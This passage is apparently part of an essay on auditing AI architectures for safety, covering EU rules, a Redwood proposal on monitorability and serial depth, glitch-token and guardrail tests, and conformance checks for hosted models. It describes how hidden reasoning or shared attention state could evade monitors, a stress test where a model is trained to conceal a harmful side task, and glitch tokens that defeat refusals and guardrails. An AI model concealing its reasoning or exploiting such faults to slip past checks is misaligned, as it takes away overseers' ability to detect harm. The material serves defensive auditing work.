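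- the foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasons for calling the risk acceptable would no longer hold
- new architectures that substantially improve efficiency or capability
- changes that affect safeguards, such as a chain of thought that people find harder to read

Design assumptions fit naturally under the requirement about foreseeable conditions. For example, a company could write that its safety case holds only while the model runs no more than four loops per token. Companies must update the report when a model's capabilities or behaviour change materially. The code lists further training, new tools and more computing power at run time as possible causes. It does not list a change of number format, but such a change would also require an update if its effects were large enough. Companies also agree to keep a detailed description of the architecture, which the AI Office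 can request.

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and the duties for new models took effect that August. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

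Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) confirms that enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

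These rules require a company to describe its architecture and justify its choices, but they do not list specific architectural faults it must rule out.

### Redwood's proposal

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), put forward a week after Astra's release, is narrower but more demanding. It covers designs that could let models reason or communicate without readable text, and it asks AI companies to do three things.

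The companies would regularly report how much hidden reasoning their designs allow, and outsiders would verify the reports. Redwood suggests opaque serial depth, the longest computation between readable steps, as the basic measure. A company could state its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, with both calculated by the same published method. This would avoid the problem with OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-4, which is that GPT-4's design is secret. Companies could also report how much a new design improves a model's ability to work without written reasoning, compared with how much it improves the model's overall ability.

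They would also share evidence about how well people can monitor their models, roughly every six months and perhaps whenever a new design greatly increases the depth. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets.

Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show such a design is acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants companies to indicate how much they invest in risky designs, for instance as a rough share of their research computing.

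The scheme would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that companies use only internally. EU reporting focuses on models that companies put on the market, and by then they have chosen the design and paid for training. Redwood notes that stopping work on an unsuitable architecture costs less early in research.

Depth does not capture every risk. If agents shared parts of their stored attention keys and values, they could exchange unreadable information with only a small increase in depth, so Redwood also asks for a description of how agents communicate. The proposal does not address glitch tokens, rounding or guardrails that fail on long documents. An architecture audit based only on this proposal would cover just one of the six cases.

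### Is it enough to test behaviour?

One could object that architecture matters only because it affects what a model does, so thorough tests of its behaviour make inspecting its design unnecessary. Testing also shows how large a problem is, which inspecting the design seldom does.

Rare triggers are the main difficulty for this view. If a fault affects a share p of requests at random, n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, 10,000 tests have a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects one request in 100,000, but that fault would cause about 100 failures a day in a service with ten million daily requests.

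Knowing a model's design can make the search for faults much shorter. Tang and colleagues could look for glitch tokens by listing every vocabulary entry and testing each one, rather than waiting for the tokens to appear in random prompts. A defender of testing can fairly reply that this was also a behavioural test, but designing it required knowing what a vocabulary is, so the example supports using both testing and knowledge of the design. The defender can add that many rare faults do little harm, and that a list of them could distract from common ones.

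A system can also change after it is tested. When Anthropic changed its sampling code, the change exposed a bug that its evaluations had missed. Anthropic then introduced continuous tests of the deployed system. These are probably the best option for someone who relies on testing alone, but they can also miss rare faults. If the safety case recorded the number format, kernels and routing settings used for each test result, engineers would know which tests to repeat when they changed one of them.

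### Trade secrets

A company's architecture can be very valuable to competitors, and even a summary may reveal some of it. For example, a sudden jump in reported depth would suggest that a company had started looping its layers. Redwood concedes that its scheme would involve sharing some intellectual property but argues that the public interest justifies doing so.

Much of the checking does not require publication. A company can audit its own design internally, and the AI Act protects trade secrets in documents that regulators receive. Redwood suggests that outside verifiers could interview employees without seeing the architecture, and that employees would have a way to report false statements to them. This protects secrets but is somewhat less reliable, because the verifier has to trust the company's account of its design unless an employee objects. A published method would let outsiders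 check the formula but not the numbers that went into it.

Some people want far more openness than an architecture audit needs. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes a plan from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would let each other see all AI research, including architecture designs, as part of an arms-control agreement. The objection about secrets is weaker against a confidential audit than against public disclosure.

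### Paperwork

Safety engineers call a safety case "paper safety" when it merely approves a decision someone has already made. An architecture section could easily become paper safety too, especially if 20 words are enough to complete it. Regulators may also lack the staff to examine a longer one. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit.

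Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models to do well on existing alignment tests. She therefore worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has come too soon.

This criticism applies less to architecture than to a model's intentions. Good behavior in a test cannot disguise whether an expert has limited capacity or how often each vocabulary entry occurs in the training text. These facts are also less important for the risk that concerns Cotra, because a model could pass every check of its tokenizer and number format and still try to deceive its developers.

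A developer can also check some of these facts with little effort before the main training run, for example by counting tokens or calculating depth. Such checks can raise false alarms, as the depth measure apparently did for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but a false alarm at this stage may require only a further test. Early checks are most useful for choices that are hard to reverse, such as looping a model's layers. They are less useful for glitch tokens, since a substitution table can repair most of them in a finished model.

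The risk of paperwork is a good reason not to require a complete description of the design in every safety case, but it doesn't justify leaving out an assumption on which the safety claim depends. In the cyber example, the developer would need to add one premise, the settings it used in testing, and evidence that the deployed version is no more capable than the tested one.

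## What an architecture audit would check

No standard architecture audit exists, but researchers and companies have published tests for most of the faults one would look for. A developer could combine these tests in five steps:

1. List the system's components and the versions that users actually receive.
2. Before training, check the design choices that are costly to change later.
3. After training, test the finished weights.
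4. Test the deployed system on its real hardware.
5. Decide which later changes call for a repeat, and of which tests.

No standards body has set pass marks, so any threshold is a judgement about how much risk a particular use can bear.

### Listing what users receive

A model's name does not identify the system that answers a request. Claude, for example, runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, according to InfoQ. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that two quantized models labelled "INT4" can differ in their rounding method, calibration text, layers kept at higher precision, kernels and hardware. The paper recommends approving only the combination that testers measured.

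An audit's inventory would therefore include:

- the weights and tokenizer, each with a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes
- the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins
- the position settings and the longest input allowed
- the number formats of the weights, the calculations and the stored keys and values
- the serving program, kernels, compiler and processors
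- any limits on expert capacity, and the number of loops
- the sampling settings and guardrail models

Small items on this list, such as chat templates and sampling settings, can matter a lot. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, which describes debugging the Kimi K2 model on the vLLM serving program, advises users to choose copies of the model with chat templates newer than a particular revision. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, investigated complaints about odd benchmark scores and traced many of them to wrong sampling settings.

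A program can compare every server with the inventory, and it is reasonable to require an exact match. This comparison would not detect a fault inside a component whose version is correct, such as the compiler bug that affected Claude.

### Checks before training

Five design choices are worth checking before the main training run. The criteria in this table are suggestions.

| Design choice | Possible pass criterion | What the check can miss |
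|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Every ordinary entry occurs often enough in the training text | Entries that occur often, but only in one repeated document |
| Position range | No rotation angle in use exceeds those in training | Dilution by harmless text |
| Number format | The largest value in a trial run is at most a tenth of the format's limit | Rare inputs that produce larger values |
| Routing capacity | No expert drops tokens, and other requests do not affect the choice of experts | Safety training that mainly changes the router |
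| Serial depth | At most 1.5 times the depth of the previous model, unless extra monitoring tests succeed | How well the model learns to use its depth |

To check the tokenizer, the developer can count how often each vocabulary entry appears in the training text while converting that text to tokens, which has to happen anyway. The right minimum count is unknown, but the developer can estimate it from an earlier model by finding the count below which that model's entries usually fail, then requiring more than that.

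A second tokenizer test converts every entry to text and back. Land and Bartolo used it to find that the Gemma and Yi models had entries for HTML tags that their tokenizers could never produce, because an earlier step split the tags. The Gemma team released a fix after hearing from them. Land and Bartolo also found that GPT-2's entries for the tab and carriage return seemed untrained, which suggests that its developers cleaned the training text differently from users' input. An audit should confirm that both go through the same cleaning.

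The position check is a short calculation from the rotation speeds. For example, doubling Llama 2's input limit without adjusting the encoding would increase the slowest pair's maximum rotation from 0.075 to 0.15 of a turn, which is outside its trained range.

To check that a number format has enough range, the developer can train a small trial model and record the largest value at every step of the calculation. This includes intermediate results, because the square of a massive activation can overflow FP16 even when the activation itself fits. The developer also needs to measure the final model, since its values may be larger.

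The routing check mostly involves reading the design. If experts have limited capacity, the capacity formula shows whether they can fill up. The auditor also has to ask whether any time-saving method chooses experts for a whole batch at once.

Serial depth has the most convenient tool. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a program that calculates an upper bound on serial depth from a model's code in a few seconds. Careful calculation by hand can take hours. The program needs only the architecture, so a developer can compare designs before training any of them. Its bounds for the Gemma 3 models are about 28% too high, mainly because it misses ways to merge steps. For example, it counts adding a constant after a sum as a separate step. It supports about 75 basic operations, and someone has to work out a formula by hand for any others.

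The bound should cover the largest number of loops the software allows, not just the default. Sheffield and colleagues also suggest that companies disclose when they train a model on the output of a much deeper one.

### Checks on the trained model

The first test of the finished weights scans the whole vocabulary for faulty tokens. Auditors can use the program Land and Bartolo published, which ranks tokens by their embeddings, or the three-task test that Tang and colleagues used. Every model tested so far has some faulty tokens, so a realistic criterion is that none of them affects safety in the intended use.

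To test repetition, the auditor gives the model inputs that each repeat one common word, using several words and several lengths up to the longest supported input. This variety is needed because some words may not make the model drift into unrelated text, and models differ widely in how many repeats cause the drift. The model passes if it repeats the word, stops or declines, and never drifts. The test can miss sequences of different tokens that have the same effect.

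Tests of refusals and guardrails should cover every supported length. Guardrail tests can follow the design of Chen and colleagues, which uses eight lengths and five positions for the unsafe passage, for 40 combinations. They screened the harmless filler with several guardrails and discarded any piece that at least one flagged as unsafe. Otherwise, a guardrail could score well by reacting to the filler instead of the unsafe passage.

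An audit could require a guardrail's detection rate at every input length to stay within 5 percentage points of its rate at the shortest length. None of the 15 guardrails tested would pass. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard had the smallest drop between 256 and 32,768 words, at 14.8 points, and it missed 31% of unsafe passages at the greatest length. A developer would have to split long inputs into pieces and repeat the test on the splitter and guardrail together. The test set should also include harmful goals divided into fragments, because splitting the input can hide them.

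A mixture-of-experts model needs one more test, in which the auditor restores the routing from before safety training and checks whether refusals survive.

For models with greater serial depth, Redwood Research outlines a stress test of monitoring. The model receives an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and a monitor reads its reasoning to catch the side task. Testers first ask the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, then train the model to conceal the side task, and perhaps then train it heavily. The result depends on how hard the testers try, so a model that hides nothing when simply asked to has passed only the weakest version of the test.

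### Checks on the deployed system

The deployed system should behave like a reference copy that has the same weights and runs in FP32 with a fixed order of addition. The auditor sends both the same prompts while varying the deployed system's processor type and batch size.

Requiring identical text is too strict for most uses, since harmless rounding differences can change the wording. The auditor can instead compare outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether the model refuses. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends counting the individual items that change as well as comparing averages, because gains and losses can cancel in an average. For refusals, the auditor could require that no request moves from refusal to compliance, and rerun any borderline case.

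A finer comparison uses the probabilities of the output tokens. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of companies that host models, scores each service on 1,024 prompts at temperature zero:

F = 100 · (1 − KL / Z)

Here KL is a symmetric version of the divergence between the service's probabilities and those of the model maker's own service, and Z is a constant that sets the scale. A score of at least 99.5 counts as faithful, 95 to 99.5 as drifted, and anything lower as quantized or modified.

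An audit could require a score of 99.5 on every type of processor, but a test of 1,024 prompts could easily miss a rare fault. The benchmark also treats the maker's own service as correct, so it could not have detected a fault like Claude's if every platform shared it.

The NaN check is simpler. An engineer replaces the guardrail's score with NaN, then with a missing value, then with an unreadable one, and confirms that the program blocks the reply each time. One run of each case is enough if the code is deterministic, but every path a reply can take to the user needs its own test.

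Some guardrails often give unreadable verdicts on long inputs. At 32,768 words, these verdicts made up more than a third of the outputs of WildGuard and Nemotron Guard V3, between 6% and 8% for two other guardrails, and less than 0.3% for the remaining 11. Blocking every document that gets an unreadable verdict from WildGuard would stop a large share of harmless documents, so an operator might let documents with unreadable verdicts through instead. The audit should set a limit on the share of unreadable verdicts and check how the system handles them. Neither check detects an overflow that the software converts into an ordinary but wrong score.

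### When to repeat the tests

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, including fine-tuning | All tests of the trained model |
| New tokenizer or chat template | Token counts, vocabulary scan, refusals |
| Longer inputs or different position settings | Position range, refusals and guardrails at every length |
| New number format, kernel, compiler or processor | Comparison with the reference, NaN handling |
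| New batch size, expert capacity or expert-sharing method | Refusals in mixed batches |
| More loops | Serial depth, monitoring tests |
| New guardrail or blocking rule | Guardrails at every length, NaN handling |

This table cannot cover every change. A routine adjustment to load balancing made one of Claude's faults much more common, and few engineers would have expected that adjustment to need a safety test. Running a small set of tests continuously would help catch problems like this.

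Aviation has similar rules. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have and requires more verification at higher levels. When a manufacturer reuses approved software with a different compiler or processor, some earlier test results may no longer count. AI developers could adopt both ideas. The rest of the standard is harder to apply to AI because its tests are based on written requirements for what the software must do, and nobody can write a complete list of those for a language model.

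### A worked example with Llama-3.1-8B

An audit can check every vocabulary entry by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 128,256 entries, this takes 384,768 runs. Tang and colleagues allowed up to 64 tokens per answer, so the answers would total at most 24.6 million tokens. Generating them at an assumed speed of 5,000 tokens per second would take less than an hour and a half.

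Their scan flagged 22,026 entries. The auditor can sort them by their most serious failure.

| Failure | Entries | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot repeat the text | 11,733 | Test for effects on safety |
| Repeats it but misspells it | 4,846 | Test if the application handles codes or names letter by letter |
| Only miscounts its characters | 5,447 | Record it |

From the first group, the auditor sets aside entries that ordinary text can never produce. Each of the others then goes through three tests that compare the entry with the same string in different tokens. An entry is safety-relevant if it causes any of these changes:

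- The model answers a harmful request that it otherwise refuses.
- A guardrail changes its verdict from unsafe to safe.
- An agent puts the wrong name into a command.

Whether a misreading affects safety depends on the application. Reading "bsite" as "website" is harmless in a chat, but an agent asked to delete a folder called "bsite" might delete "website" instead.

The guardrail needs its own scan. Llama Guard 3 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B, so it may well have many of the same faulty entries, and a string that disrupts the main model could also disrupt the filter meant to protect it.

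Tang and colleagues tested how glitch tokens affect refusals in the 70-billion-parameter version, but not in this smaller one. In the larger model, 17.3% of harmful requests with a glitch token got unsafe answers, and replacing the tokens lowered this to 4.1%. In the smaller model, their replacement table repaired 18,722 of the 22,026 entries. An auditor would want to know how many of the remaining 3,304 are safety-relevant.

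The model has no router and runs each layer once, so the other design checks are short. It has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a limit of 131,072 tokens. The formula from Sheffield and colleagues gives a serial depth of about 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. No open model with written reasoning exceeds 17,000, and this model is well below that.

### What 300 trials without a failure support

Suppose the auditor takes 300 harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B refuses and adds a different flagged string, drawn at random, to each. With the replacement table switched on, the model still refuses all 300. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

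p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A model with a failure rate of 1% or more would refuse 300 times in a row less than 5% of the time, so 300 straight refusals support a failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. If there are no failures in n trials, the upper limit is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and three failures would raise it to about 2.6%.

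The calculation holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the inputs the system will receive. Three hundred rewordings of one request would be much weaker evidence. The result also doesn't cover inputs that someone chooses to cause a failure. If the auditor had drawn the 300 strings from the 11,733 that the model cannot repeat, up to about 115 of those strings could still be harmful, and an attacker needs only one. For a finite list such as a vocabulary, testing every entry is better than sampling.

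Scoring errors also weaken the result. If the program that judges the answers misses half of the unsafe ones, 300 apparent successes support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 2%.

Testing many conditions makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. If a guardrail misses 1% of unsafe passages in each of the 40 combinations of length and position, and the auditor runs 300 trials per combination, there is an 87% chance that at least one combination shows no failures. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1% in all 40, the auditor needs about 670 trials without a failure in each, or nearly 27,000 in total.

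The 300 refusals are hypothetical, but a safety case could use such a result as follows.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a harmful request contains a randomly drawn flagged string, the assistant answers fewer than 1% of the requests it would otherwise refuse |
| Argument | The replacement table gives the model tokens it can handle, so the string should not disturb its refusals |
| Evidence | A scan of all 128,256 entries, and 300 such requests with no unsafe answer |
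| Remaining doubt | An attacker could choose the string or combine several, the judge may have missed unsafe answers, and 3,304 entries have no working replacement |

The evidence applies only to the configuration in the inventory. After any fine-tuning, the developer would have to rebuild the table and run the 300 requests again.

### Conformance tests for hosted models

Many companies host open models, and customers have noticed that the same model can perform differently depending on the host. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, called for a conformance suite, a shared set of test cases that any host or customer could run. He noted that one would be easy to build if models always gave the same answer. OpenAI already had a partial suite for gpt-oss that checks details such as the tool-calling format.

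Moonshot AI's version for Kimi is broader. It first checks that the host enforces the required sampling settings, and goes no further if any of those tests fail. Five benchmarks follow, each meant to expose a particular fault:

- a five-minute test of reading text in images
- a test of how the host prepares other images
- long mathematics answers, which can reveal quantization damage or faults in the stored keys and values
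- a test of whether the model calls tools at the right times and in the right format
- a programming task that requires many steps

The company also gives hosts early access to new models so they can run the tests before release. The public cannot run the programming test because it depends on software that Moonshot AI has not released.

The settings check can have a strict pass mark because each answer is either right or wrong. According to *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, the documentation for this check in the testing tool EvalScope, a correct host should reject every forbidden setting, accept every default and return no errors. The benchmarks need some tolerance because a correct host's scores vary between runs.

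Conformance tests check whether a host runs the model as its maker intended. A model can pass them and still be unsafe, because a faithful copy includes the original's glitch tokens and its weakness on long inputs. An architecture audit would group these tests with the comparison against a reference.

### Cost

Most of these checks take little computation compared with training a model. Calculating serial depth takes seconds. Building the replacement table for Llama-3.1-8B took 0.61 hours on a server with eight GPUs. The full Kimi suite takes about 15 hours on two such servers, or 240 GPU-hours. Willison, in *TIL*, describes running one of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests on a laptop in about three and a half hours, with 30 mathematics questions asked eight times each.

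Testing guardrails on long inputs would probably take the most computing. The average length in the eight-length design is 8,160 words, so a guardrail would have to read about 220 million words over 27,000 trials. The auditor could run fewer trials for the middle positions and more at the lengths users send most often. People's time may cost more than computing, particularly the time needed to decide which flagged entries matter in a given application.

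### Who could do it, and with what access

The developer can best run the audit because it has the training text, the weights and the serving software, but it also has a reason to overlook problems close to a release date. An outside evaluator could repeat a sample of the tests and check that the inventory matches what the servers run. A regulator could ask for the inventory, the pass criteria and the results, and have an evaluator confirm some of them, since it is unlikely to run hundreds of thousands of prompts itself.

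Some checks work without the weights, and others do not.

| Access | Possible checks |
|---|---|
| Only the public service | Repetition, refusals at different lengths, some conformance tests |
| The service and its token probabilities | Also a closer comparison with a reference |
| Public weights | Also the embedding scan, routing tests, and tests in other number formats |
| The developer's records | Also token counts, serial depth, and NaN handling inside the system |

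If a company publishes its tokenizer, outsiders can also test vocabulary entries through the public service, though they cannot see the embeddings.

For a hosted open model, outsiders can run their own copy as the reference. *DiFR* (2025) describes an audit of several companies that host Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers collected about 500,000 output tokens from each company at temperature zero and measured how well they matched a local copy in BF16. The scores varied substantially between companies. A dishonest host could search for outputs that pass the test, but this would make its service slower and more expensive.

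### How audits go wrong

The most basic mistake is to test a different system from the one users receive. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a method for checking hosted models, distinguishes four ways a service can deviate from what it advertises: persistent deviation, intermittent deviation, substitution of another model, and adaptive routing of requests. A single test session is most likely to find a persistent deviation. Finding an intermittent one requires tests at different times and levels of traffic. If a host can recognise test prompts and route them to a better system, the auditor needs prompts that look like ordinary use, sent from ordinary accounts.

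An auditor can also mistake a harmless difference in output for tampering. Du and colleagues point out that a copy of a model in a different number format may fail to reproduce the text in a company's logs, even when the copy and the original are both working correctly. Settings that make a program repeatable do not prevent this, because they remove variation within one format but not between two. The auditor should match the format before treating a difference as suspicious.

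Other mistakes come from how people use the results. A developer who sets the pass criterion after seeing the scores can always pass. Averages can hide a complete failure at one length or on one type of processor, so the report should also give the worst result. Hosts who know the exact prompts in advance may fix only the failures on those prompts, which is a reason to keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly.
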